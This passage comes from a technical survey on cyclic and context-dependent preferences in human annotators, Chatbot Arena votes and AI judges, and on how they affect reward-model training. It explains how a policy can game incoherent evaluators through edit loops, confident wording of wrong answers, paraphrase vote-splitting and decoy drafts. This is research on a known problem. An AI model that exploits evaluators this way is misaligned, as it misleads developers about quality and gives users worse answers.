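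A policy can gain from a loop of edits even when the judge's preferences are consistent. Suppose drafts A, B and C have scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, and each edit earns the new draft's probability of beating the old one, minus one half. Improving the draft in two small steps, from C to B and then B to A, earns 0.25 each time, and returning from A to C in one large step loses 0.40. The loop therefore earns 0.10, although the judge has a clear ranking and fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Colaço Carr and colleagues state that preference margins are differences in reward only if the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Win probabilities minus one half fail this test even under Bradley–Terry.

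Rewarding each edit with its log odds solves this second problem, since 1.1 plus 1.1 minus 2.2 is zero, but it does not solve the first. In the 60% cycle, each edit would earn a reward of 0.41 and each lap 1.22. The reward for a lap is the loop sum, which must be zero for scores to fit, by Xing's condition.

Some 2026 systems that reward revision do not use a pairwise judge. *Assembling the CREW* (2026) trains several agents to write the related-work sections of papers and rewards gains in quality scores, some of them based on a human-written version. *ProCrit* (2026) rewards a sarcasm-detection model for improving on its draft, measured against the correct label. Such rewards must count losses as well as gains, or the policy can earn reward by damaging a draft and then repairing it, as in the bicycle problem. The policy should also have a reason to write a good first draft, because a worse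 one leaves more room for improvement. *ProCrit* therefore rewards drafts separately.

Colaço Carr and colleagues show that pairwise preferences can also guide long tasks without rewarding loops. Their method compares each step with a random step from the policy's own long-run behaviour rather than with the previous step. A policy that spends equal time on drafts A, B and C in the 60% cycle gets no net reward, since each draft beats one of the others as often as it loses to the other. Every policy's long-run average reward is zero under this method, because each pair of steps counts once in each direction. The policy learns by finding which actions do better than its average.

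Circling can still be the right behaviour. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm must satisfy cyclic preferences, and the best policy traces a circle with the arm's fingertip. It is optimal because no other policy beats it on average, and it would gain nothing from circling faster.

### Choosing the wording

A policy does not need a cycle or a series of edits if the evaluator gives the same content different scores in different wordings. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to a correct and a wrong answer, each written in three styles:

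| | Plain | Bulleted | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answer | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The correct answer scores higher on average, at 1.73 against 1.57 for the wrong answer. But training favours the response with the highest individual score, which is the wrong answer in the confident style. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the wrong answer about 95% of the time, nearly always in that style.

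The gain grows with the number of wordings available. If wording shifts a score at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of ten wordings scores about 0.8 above the average and the best of a thousand about 1.6. A model can word an answer in far more than a thousand ways. Some differences in score are legitimate, since a clear explanation is better than a muddled one, but the part that readers would not endorse can be large. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that in one training run, about 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the answers were rephrased.

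### Options that should not matter

The scores can also depend on which other responses annotators see. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trace this problem to a standard assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio between two responses' chances of being chosen never depends on what else is on the list. The Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to lists of more than two responses, makes this assumption.

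IIA fails when two options mean the same thing. In an example from Xu and colleagues, half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Given the options "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still pick "dog", while the cat lovers split between the other two. A model that assumes IIA, and treats "dog" and "cat" as equally popular and "cat" and "feline" as equivalent, predicts a third for each.

This can reverse the ranking a reward model learns. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and each list contains two wordings of the popular idea and one of the unpopular idea. The two popular wordings each get 30% of the choices and the unpopular one gets 40%, so its fitted score is 0.29 higher than theirs. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities for the three wordings, the policy expresses the unpopular idea 90% of the time. If annotators had compared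 one wording of each idea, the popular one would have scored 0.41 higher.

Xu and colleagues derive how large a majority has to be to survive this effect. Assume that each list contains n responses from the starting policy, which expresses the popular idea a fraction ζ of the time, and that annotators do not care about wording. With enough data, training drives the popular idea out completely if the share of annotators who prefer it is below

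$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

For pairs, this threshold is always one half, so the majority wins. For lists of four from a policy that expresses the popular idea 80% of the time, it is 66%, so a majority of 60% loses. The incentive is perverse because the threshold rises as the starting policy gets better at giving people what they want. If the policy expresses the popular idea only 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 29%. Developers who drew each round's lists from the latest policy could therefore see it swing back and forth between the two ideas, even though no annotator has cyclic preferences.

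Xu and colleagues confirmed that the reversal also occurs in a real reward model, not only in the simplified mathematics. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, then used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who preferred GPT-4's fuller answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred one in about 70% of test comparisons. A reward model trained on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers scored GPT-3.5's answers higher and did worse than chance. The experiment used only one question and simulated annotators, and the lists were designed to provoke the failure.

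Xu and colleagues acknowledge that standard reward models trained on pairs avoid this failure, but some other methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, scores a response by the log of the policy's own probability of producing it. If the popular idea has 10 equivalent wordings and the unpopular one has N, the policy expresses the popular idea with probability 15/(15 + N). That is the intended 60% when N is 10, but only 13% when N is 100. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to write a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one.

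### Which of these are money pumps

If each edit earns the judge's stated probability minus one half, the revision loop has the structure of a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) defines a Dutch book as a sure loss from bets that each look fair. The judge favours every edit, so the policy is certain to gain even though the draft returns to where it started. If the judge only names a winner, each edit earns either plus or minus one half. Nine edits around the 60% cycle still earn 0.9 on average, but the total is negative about 27% of the time.

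Even in the certain case, the developer and possibly the user bear the loss, not the judge. The developer pays to compute the edits and gets a policy that has learned to make pointless ones, and a user may wait through nine edits only to receive the first draft.

A policy can keep collecting reward from a loop until the task ends, because a reward function has no wealth to exhaust. By contrast, a trader can be sure of taking only a limited share of an incoherent forecaster's wealth. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest such share as D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between two forecasts that should agree, such as today's forecast and the average of the forecasts expected after an update. If D is 0.25, the trader can be sure of taking a fifth.

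Self-play around a cycle resembles a money pump because the developer pays for each round of training and may end up with the original policy. But the developer can stop at any time, and testing each new version against all the earlier ones would reveal the cycle. Beating a fixed opponent is less like a money pump because it involves no series of trades. The policy does beat its opponent, but users who would have preferred another response, such as G in the earlier example, are worse off.

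An evaluator whose valuation changes with wording is open to a true Dutch book. Suppose a language model puts the probability of an event at 0.60 under one description and 0.50 under another. A trader could sell it a one-dollar bet on the event at 60 cents, buy the same bet back at 50 cents, and keep 10 cents whether or not the event happened. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) calls a set of bets that profits from different prices in different formats a cross-format book. A policy in training takes only one side of this trade, by submitting its answer in the wording that the evaluator scores higher. The developer then overestimates the answer's quality, and users get a worse answer if a better one scored lower because of its wording.

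## Cycles and context dependence in human votes

The cycles in the examples so far are strong, with each response beating the next 60% or 73% of the time. Human votes on chatbots also depart from what single scores predict by more than chance would explain, but usually by only a few percentage points. Psychologists have found strong cycles in individual people, mostly with options designed to produce them.

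### A test on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for a cyclic component in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 connected pairs among 32 models. The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes.

Some of that cyclic component would appear even if scores described the voters perfectly, because a limited number of votes gives only a rough estimate of each win rate. Xing estimated how much with a parametric bootstrap, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and then simulates new votes from those scores, with as many votes for each pair as in the real data. The simulated voters have no cyclic component, so any that appears in their votes is noise. Over 2,000 simulations, the cyclic component averaged 2.5%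 and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of them (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100.

The effect is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing's rough correction for noise reduces this to 0.0013. The 73% cycle described earlier loses about a hundred times the corrected figure. By Xing's formula for the loss, 0.0013 bits corresponds to win rates that typically differ from the scores' predictions by about two percentage points. No trio of models stood out. The largest loop sum was three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable with so many trios. The test therefore detects a cyclic component but does not identify an actual cycle.

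The result depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. If 31% of votes are ties, counting them this way turns a 60–40 split among the decisive votes into 57–43. This moves all the log odds towards zero and makes the cyclic component harder to distinguish from noise. Xing regards ties as uninformative votes that dilute the signal. But a tie can also be a considered judgment that two answers are equally good, in which case there is no obvious reason to exclude it.

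### Votes between related models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports a more specific failure of Bradley–Terry in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. It starts from an old idea in choice theory: people compare two nearly identical options on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than its overall appeal would suggest. To test this, the study adds a multiplier to the usual formula for the log odds:

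$$\ell_{ij} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here s is a model's score, and k is 1 for unrelated models. A larger k makes votes more one-sided for a given difference in scores. The study classified every pair by the models' names and documentation before looking at any votes.

| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
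| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied a rate of 60.3%. The log odds around a loop through those opponents therefore add up to about 0.19 instead of zero.

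The 2025 data contain far fewer votes, and the three multipliers are significant only when tested together. In the larger dataset, the effect remained when the study gave each model a new score every week and when it reweighted the votes to match the mix of prompts. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launch timing does not explain the effect. Counting ties as half wins again changes the result, lowering the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19.

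None of this requires a cycle, since a positive multiplier never changes which model wins most of the votes. The study also tested a preference model that can represent cycles. It reduced the prediction loss by at most 0.0002 nats per vote, compared with a total loss of about 1.05 nats, and made predictions worse for pairs it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that any cycles among Arena models are weak or rare.

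The finding also counts against uneven attention as the main explanation. If voters had trouble telling two near-copies apart, Xing's model would predict less decisive votes between them, but the votes are more decisive. Greater decisiveness can still distort a ranking, as in Xing's three-response example. Suppose B and C are versions of one model and A is unrelated. With weak preferences, equal sampling and a multiplier of 1.37, B would overtake A only if A's true lead over B were less than about an eighth of B's lead over C.

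Such close calls seem to be uncommon, since correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard. Models move by an average of 2.2 points and at most 8 on Arena's Elo scale, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On votes held back for testing, ordinary scores put the log odds between related models about 9% too close to even. However, when the correction was fitted to older votes and applied to newer models, the improvement in these odds was too small to establish.

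### Cycles in individual people

Arena's data cannot show whether any one voter has cyclic preferences. Psychologists can test this by giving the same person the same choices many times, and they have found some strong cycles. In Tversky's gambling experiment, one participant chose each gamble over the next, slightly safer one 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the safest over the riskiest 85% of the time. Another participant said in an interview that he chose the higher prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When the participants were told about transitivity afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

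The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a short test of 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning. The pattern is robust. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor find it in many participants across six replications.

The objection from Regenwetter and colleagues, that a person may simply switch between consistent rankings, can be put as an inequality. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so a mixture of rankings must satisfy

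$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

The dissertation adviser who teaches in three buildings reaches this limit exactly, with two-thirds at each step. Regenwetter and his colleagues tested data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies against the limit, and found no more violations than chance would produce. The same limit applies to the pooled votes of a crowd of consistent voters. A cycle with 60% majorities at each step could come entirely from disagreement between voters, but one with 73% majorities would mean that some voters were inconsistent. Staying within the limit does not prove that voters are consistent, because people with cyclic preferences can also do so.

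Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles. They gave 100 students ten sets of three lotteries, plus a control set, and had them choose between every pair in each set twice. In the set that worked best, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. Most choices favoured Y over X (72%), X over Z (73%) and Z over Y (65%). In the first round 59 students made cyclic choices, and in the second 60 did. About 25 would be expected to do so if every student chose by coin flip, and at most about 33 if every student drew a new consistent ranking for each choice.

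The evidence from the other sets is weaker. Across all ten, 26.5% of the choice patterns were cycles, hardly more than coin flips would give. But the students were not choosing at random, since they made the same three choices in both rounds 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for coin flips. About a third of these repeated patterns were cycles. Small changes to the lotteries had large effects. When Butler and Pogrebna raised X's lower prize to £5 and changed Z's prizes to £30 and £3, cycles fell from 119 in 200 to 42. In the control set, only 6% of patterns were cycles.

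Butler and Pogrebna also found context dependence. When students ranked all three lotteries in the most successful set, they put Y, the certain £10, first 48.5% of the time, although they had chosen it over Z in only 35.5% of direct choices. Anyone who ranks Y first should also choose it over Z, so a stable mixture of consistent rankings cannot explain the difference. Adding X seems to have made Y more attractive relative to Z.

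### Whether people can be money-pumped

Tversky paid each participant for one randomly selected choice, as did Butler and Pogrebna, so nobody traded around a loop or lost money to a money pump by being inconsistent.

Cyclic choices in such an experiment are weak evidence that a trader could exploit them. Suppose a trader offered Tversky's participant five swaps around the cycle, and the participant accepted each swap as often as they made that choice in the experiment. The participant would complete the loop only 37% of the time, even without a fee. Repeating refused offers, as in Rabinowicz's money pump, would raise that figure, but the participant might then notice the loop. Tversky made the loop harder to notice by mixing in other gambles, so that people would not remember their earlier choices.

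Like the participants in these experiments, annotators face no penalty for contradicting themselves, so they have little reason to notice or correct a cycle.

### Responses to a single prompt

The Arena results do not apply directly to reward models, because they compare models across many prompts, while a reward model compares responses to one prompt. Suppose everyone ranks three models A-B-C for coding, B-C-A for essays and C-A-B for translation. If each task makes up a third of the prompts, the pooled votes form Condorcet's cycle, but a reward model can still represent these preferences because it scores the responses to each prompt separately. Pooling can also hide cycles, because cycles in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out. The 0.0013 bits in Xing's analysis is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the incoherence in the preferences a reward model has to fit.

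Cycles in human votes can be measured directly by counting them among verdicts on three or more responses to the same prompt. A search found no such counts for human-labelled training data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but counts cycles only in the verdicts of AI judges. Counting them in the human data would reveal little, because over 95% of the preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Preferences derived from a single score per comment cannot form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does contain cycles among responses to the same prompt, but it creates them by switching criteria between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

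Any future count of cycles would need careful interpretation, because Regenwetter and his colleagues point out that reversing one pair in a perfect ranking of 102 options can create anywhere from one to 100 cycles of three, depending on how far apart the two options are. A low count would not prove consistency, since Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by certain random procedures, without any fixed ranking, still produce few cycles among three options.

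*Similar Models, Broken Odds* offers some evidence about other kinds of incoherence on a single prompt. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, votes were 1.17 times as decisive when the same model had written both, although the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. The study also examined the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown together. If similar answers split the vote, as "cat" and "feline" do in the earlier example, showing a near-copy of an answer should help its rivals. This effect was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. When an answer from one of them appeared with an answer from the other instead of one from an unrelated model, the log odds of a third answer beating it rose by 0.40, enough to turn an even contest into 60–40. The 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.69, so the true effect could be much smaller.

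## Tests of AI judges for cycles and irrelevant options

Cycles are much easier to measure in AI judges than in people because a tester can have an AI judge compare the same responses as many times as needed. Nearly every judge produces some cycles, but published rates range from under 1% to more than 20%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count them.

### How to count cycles

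Researchers usually test a judge for cycles by giving it several responses to one prompt and having it compare every pair twice, once in each order. Combining the two verdicts cancels a constant preference for whichever response comes first. Eight responses make 28 pairs and 56 triples, any of which could form a cycle.

Nobody has to check the triples one by one. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

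$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Here T is the number of triples that form a cycle among n responses, and s_i is the number of other responses that response i beats. Exactly one response beats both of the others in a triple without a cycle, while none does in a cycle, so the formula subtracts the triples that have such a winner from the total number of triples.

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of triples that form cycles and Tmax is the largest number possible for a set of that size. The only triple in a set of three responses can form a cycle, but at most 20 of the 56 triples in a set of eight can, and only about a quarter of those in a very large set. If 5% of triples form cycles, the coefficient averages 0.95 for sets of three, 0.86 for sets of eight and 0.80 for very large sets. The share of triples that form cycles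 is therefore easier to compare between studies that use different set sizes.

A judge without cycles can still be unreliable. For example, a judge that followed a new random ranking in each run would never produce a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues had three models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model produced the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings changed the least from run to run.

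### Counts against probabilities

A count of cycles records which option wins each comparison, but not by how much. Suppose a judge gives A a 51% chance against B, B a 51% chance against C, and C a 51% chance against A. This is a cycle, but Bradley–Terry fits it closely. From the first two figures, it predicts that A beats C 52% of the time, compared with the judge's 49%. The earlier example with three 75% win rates has no cycle, but Bradley–Terry's prediction for A against C is off by 15 percentage points.

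*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures. The hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers form a cycle. The soft measure is the average distance between the judge's win probability for each pair of models and the probability that Bradley–Terry predicts from the other two pairs. The paper applies both measures to GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions.

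With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models clearly differed in ability, and 8.5% when all three were close. The soft measure rose from 0.112 to 0.143. Each figure comes from a single trio of models, but the same pattern appeared across all the trios that 20 models can form. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions however much the models differed in ability, not much better than the 25% expected from coin flips. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed this judge's verdict on at least one pair.

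Order effects do not explain all cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on instructions where all three of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria shift when answers are similar in quality. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer cycles than picking one order at random. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it gave slightly more, probably because opposite verdicts average out near 50%, where a tiny difference decides the winner. Having the judge reason before answering reduced order effects but increased cycles.

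The inconsistencies also affect leaderboards. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model, the fixed-opponent method described earlier. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. The overall win rates contained no cycles, but the rankings changed because the margins were inconsistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Small mismatches like this can reorder models that are nearly tied, so the number of changed places overstates the disagreement. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82% to 86%.

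### Why published rates differ

Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority verdict from three calls for each pair. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. Despite this threefold difference, all three agreed with human preferences 68% or 69% of the time.

These percentages leave out triples that Jahan and colleagues call "not testable". If B beats both A and C, the remaining comparison cannot create a cycle, so they drop the triple. This makes the published rate higher than the percentage of all triples that contain a cycle. If responses come in random order, the exclusion keeps every triple with a cycle but only a third of the others. A judge with cycles in 5% of all triples would then have a rate of about 14%. On the same assumption, the three published rates would correspond to about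 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples. Jahan and colleagues do not report how many triples the rates are based on, so it is unclear how precise they are.

Whether cycles are counted by triple or by document can matter even more. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The table gives their results for coherence and the share of documents that would contain a cycle if cycles occurred independently across triples at the same overall rate.

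| Judge | Triples in a cycle | Documents with a cycle | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

Gupta and Kumar warn that inconsistency is widespread despite the low rates per triple. For Llama, the share of documents with a cycle largely follows from the rate per triple, since a document with 56 triples has 56 chances to contain one. The Mistral result is more informative because its cycles are concentrated in half of the documents. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples formed cycles, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average. Some clustering is inevitable, since one reversed verdict can create several cycles.

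The number of violations researchers count also depends on how they treat ties. If a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C, one researcher may count a violation and another may not. Allowing ties also changes the verdicts, and in the tests by Xu and colleagues it made both order effects and violations more common.

Cycle rates also depend on how similar the responses are. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on every pair among 80 responses. Only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) formed a cycle. Nearly all of Jev's unstable verdicts were close calls. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed 11% of verdicts in which Jev gave the winner a probability between 50% and 70%, but none of the 12,103 in which it gave more than 95%. A set with many clear differences will therefore contain few cycles. Jev's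 probabilities were less consistent than its choices of winner, and in about 20% of ordered triples they violated the strong transitivity condition described earlier.

### Are the cycles noise?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue against the view that a judge has one ranking and makes random mistakes. If that view were right, repeating each comparison should make the cycles disappear. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt.

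Chawla and colleagues tested the hypothesis that each option has one underlying score, to which every choice adds independent random noise. Such preferences satisfy strong transitivity, so they measured how far, on average, the models' choices fell short of that condition. To check whether noise alone could produce as large a shortfall, they fitted a single ordering in which a larger gap between two options never lowered the higher-ranked option's chance of winning, then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it.

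In nearly every case it could not. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Pooling different prompts or orders might create such a pattern, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the wording and order fixed, and the excess remained. The median excess was only 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, but 9 points for OLMo 3 on the runaway car.

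This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the models have a single ordering with independent noise, but it does not show that their preferences are mostly cyclic. Choices can violate strong transitivity and still give a clear ranking, as in Xing's example of annotators whose attention varies from pair to pair.

Chawla and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a model holds several consistent orderings and draws one each time it answers, as if a different one of Condorcet's voters were answering. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings, with an allowance for random guessing. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, and it helped most on the runaway-car and half-life questions. On the runaway car, it used the equivalent of 4.9 orderings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and one for Gemma 4 31B. On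 factual questions, the extra orderings look more like confusion than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one.

The mixture does not explain all the violations. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained essentially one ordering, even though the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ordering for those combinations. On half-lives, the fit for OLMo 3 contained only one ordering, but the median excess was nearly 8 percentage points. Either noise that varies between pairs or real cycles could explain such cases. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

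Language models seemed more consistent in an earlier benchmark. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 make 60,000 choices between gambles like Tversky's. It tested whether the majority choices were free of cycles, and whether a mixture of consistent orderings could have produced the choices. Only 11 of 600 tests found substantial evidence of a violation, one of the first condition and ten of the second. All 11 involved models fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred with the format that combined dollar signs and percentages.

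The two studies are compatible because Chawla and colleagues rejected a single ordering with independent noise, while Song and colleagues allowed any mixture of orderings and found that the mixture usually fitted best. The gambling tests were also easier to pass. Each used only 20 choices per pair, and an inconclusive result did not count as a violation. The tests also combined both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have chosen every gamble half the time and passed.

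Gupta and Kumar describe the cycles among their summaries as sparse noise. Their evidence is that reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles did not bring the judges' rankings closer to people's. But this test could hardly have revealed a benefit, because they ranked only eight summarization systems and the repair changed the agreement by at most one pair out of 28.

A cycle matters for training if it persists when the judge's results are averaged over many calls. Averaging removes random errors, so a policy cannot exploit them for long. A cycle that comes from a mixture of orderings remains, because it is present in the average win rates that the policy learns to exploit.

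### Adding an irrelevant option

A model's preferences can be almost perfectly transitive and still shift when an irrelevant option is added. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the original two. The addition should not have changed the odds of a model choosing one original portfolio over the other, but it did for every model.

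On Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means no shift, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest at 0.92 and Gemma 4 31B lowest at 0.12. If the shift were the same in every comparison, these scores would mean changes of about 0.16 and 2.7 in the log odds, enough to turn an even choice into 54–46 and 94–6, respectively. The models had to answer without reasoning first. For most of the commercial models, the researchers estimated the odds from repeated answers, so sampling error probably accounts for some of the apparent shift.

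Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, separated the shift from the noise. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev, which had to classify banking questions, other user requests and news stories. For each text they offered the correct label A and its strongest wrong rival B, then added a third label C. C was either off-topic, random, similar to A, similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They ran every list twice, balanced the orders, and calculated

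$$y = \Delta^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2}$$

Here Δ is the change in the log odds of A over B after adding C, and n₂ and n₃ are the differences between repeated runs with two labels and with three labels, respectively. Random variation makes Δ² positive even if C has no effect, so the second term subtracts the amount expected from noise. The square root of the average y gives the typical systematic shift.

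On the two main datasets, this shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, while run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1% of the probability produced a shift of 0.20 to 0.23. These shifts were measured only on texts where both A and B were serious contenders, about a quarter of the total. Across all the banking questions, adding a paraphrase as the third label changed the top choice 15% of the time, and adding any other third label changed it 5% to 6% of the time. Repeating an identical call changed it about 1% of the time.

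Adding a paraphrase of B is a version of the "dog", "cat" and "feline" problem. If independence of irrelevant alternatives held, the paraphrase would have cut the correct label's average probability from 66% to about 49%. The probability fell only to 64% because the paraphrase took its share mostly from B. Jev was right to violate independence here, since rewording a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt the correct one. Its response to off-topic labels is harder to defend. With 255 options, mostly off-topic, the typical shift reached 1.02 and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

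Adding options can also help the correct answer. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of another decision model, found that each doubling of the number of options raised the log odds of the correct answer over its strongest rival by 0.24 to 0.54 in the base version and by 0.80 to 2.07 after fine-tuning. Removing an option can also shift probability among those that remain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a survey question on the importance of family, where dropping the answer "not at all important", which had little probability, might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%.

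Scoring each option separately avoids the problem. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, other labels shifted the ratio between two scores by no more than 0.02. But picking the label with the highest score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from the list. A reward model also scores each response separately, so it avoids the problem too but may also be less accurate. A pairwise judge compares only two responses at a time, so a third can't affect the comparison. The risk is greatest for judges that compare several responses at once, although none of these experiments tested such a judge on open-ended answers.

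Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which vote splitting cannot do. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs. For the nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and a rival had the reverse. They then added a decoy with two years in clinical decisions and five in patient care, who was worse than the first candidate on both counts but worse than the rival on only one. The decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to hire the candidate it resembled in all six jobs, and GPT-4 in five. The effect persisted when the prompt warned against it.

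Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, fake CV that is slightly worse than the real one. A policy could do the same if it could submit several drafts to a judge alongside a competitor's answer.

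## What happened when policies were trained against incoherent evaluators

Few researchers have trained a policy against an evaluator they knew to be incoherent. When such a policy fails, it is hard to show that incoherence was the cause, because evaluators also make consistent errors. If a judge always overrates long answers, for example, a policy can exploit it by writing more. Only one of the main experiments below rules out such errors, and its policies chose among at most three answers.

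### Three colours

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues trained language models to name a favourite colour. They simulated a population in which each person ranks red, green and blue, and generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one person. They fitted one copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to the comparisons as a reward model, and trained a second copy as a policy to increase that reward. As a control, they trained a third copy as a policy by self-play on the same comparisons, using a method that aims for a von Neumann winner.

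In one population, three people's rankings formed a Condorcet cycle, so each colour beat one rival two-thirds of the time and lost to the other at the same rate. The policy trained on the reward model learned to always name green, while the self-play policy named each colour about a third of the time. The reward-model policy therefore had an exploitability of 0.17, and the self-play policy's was close to zero.

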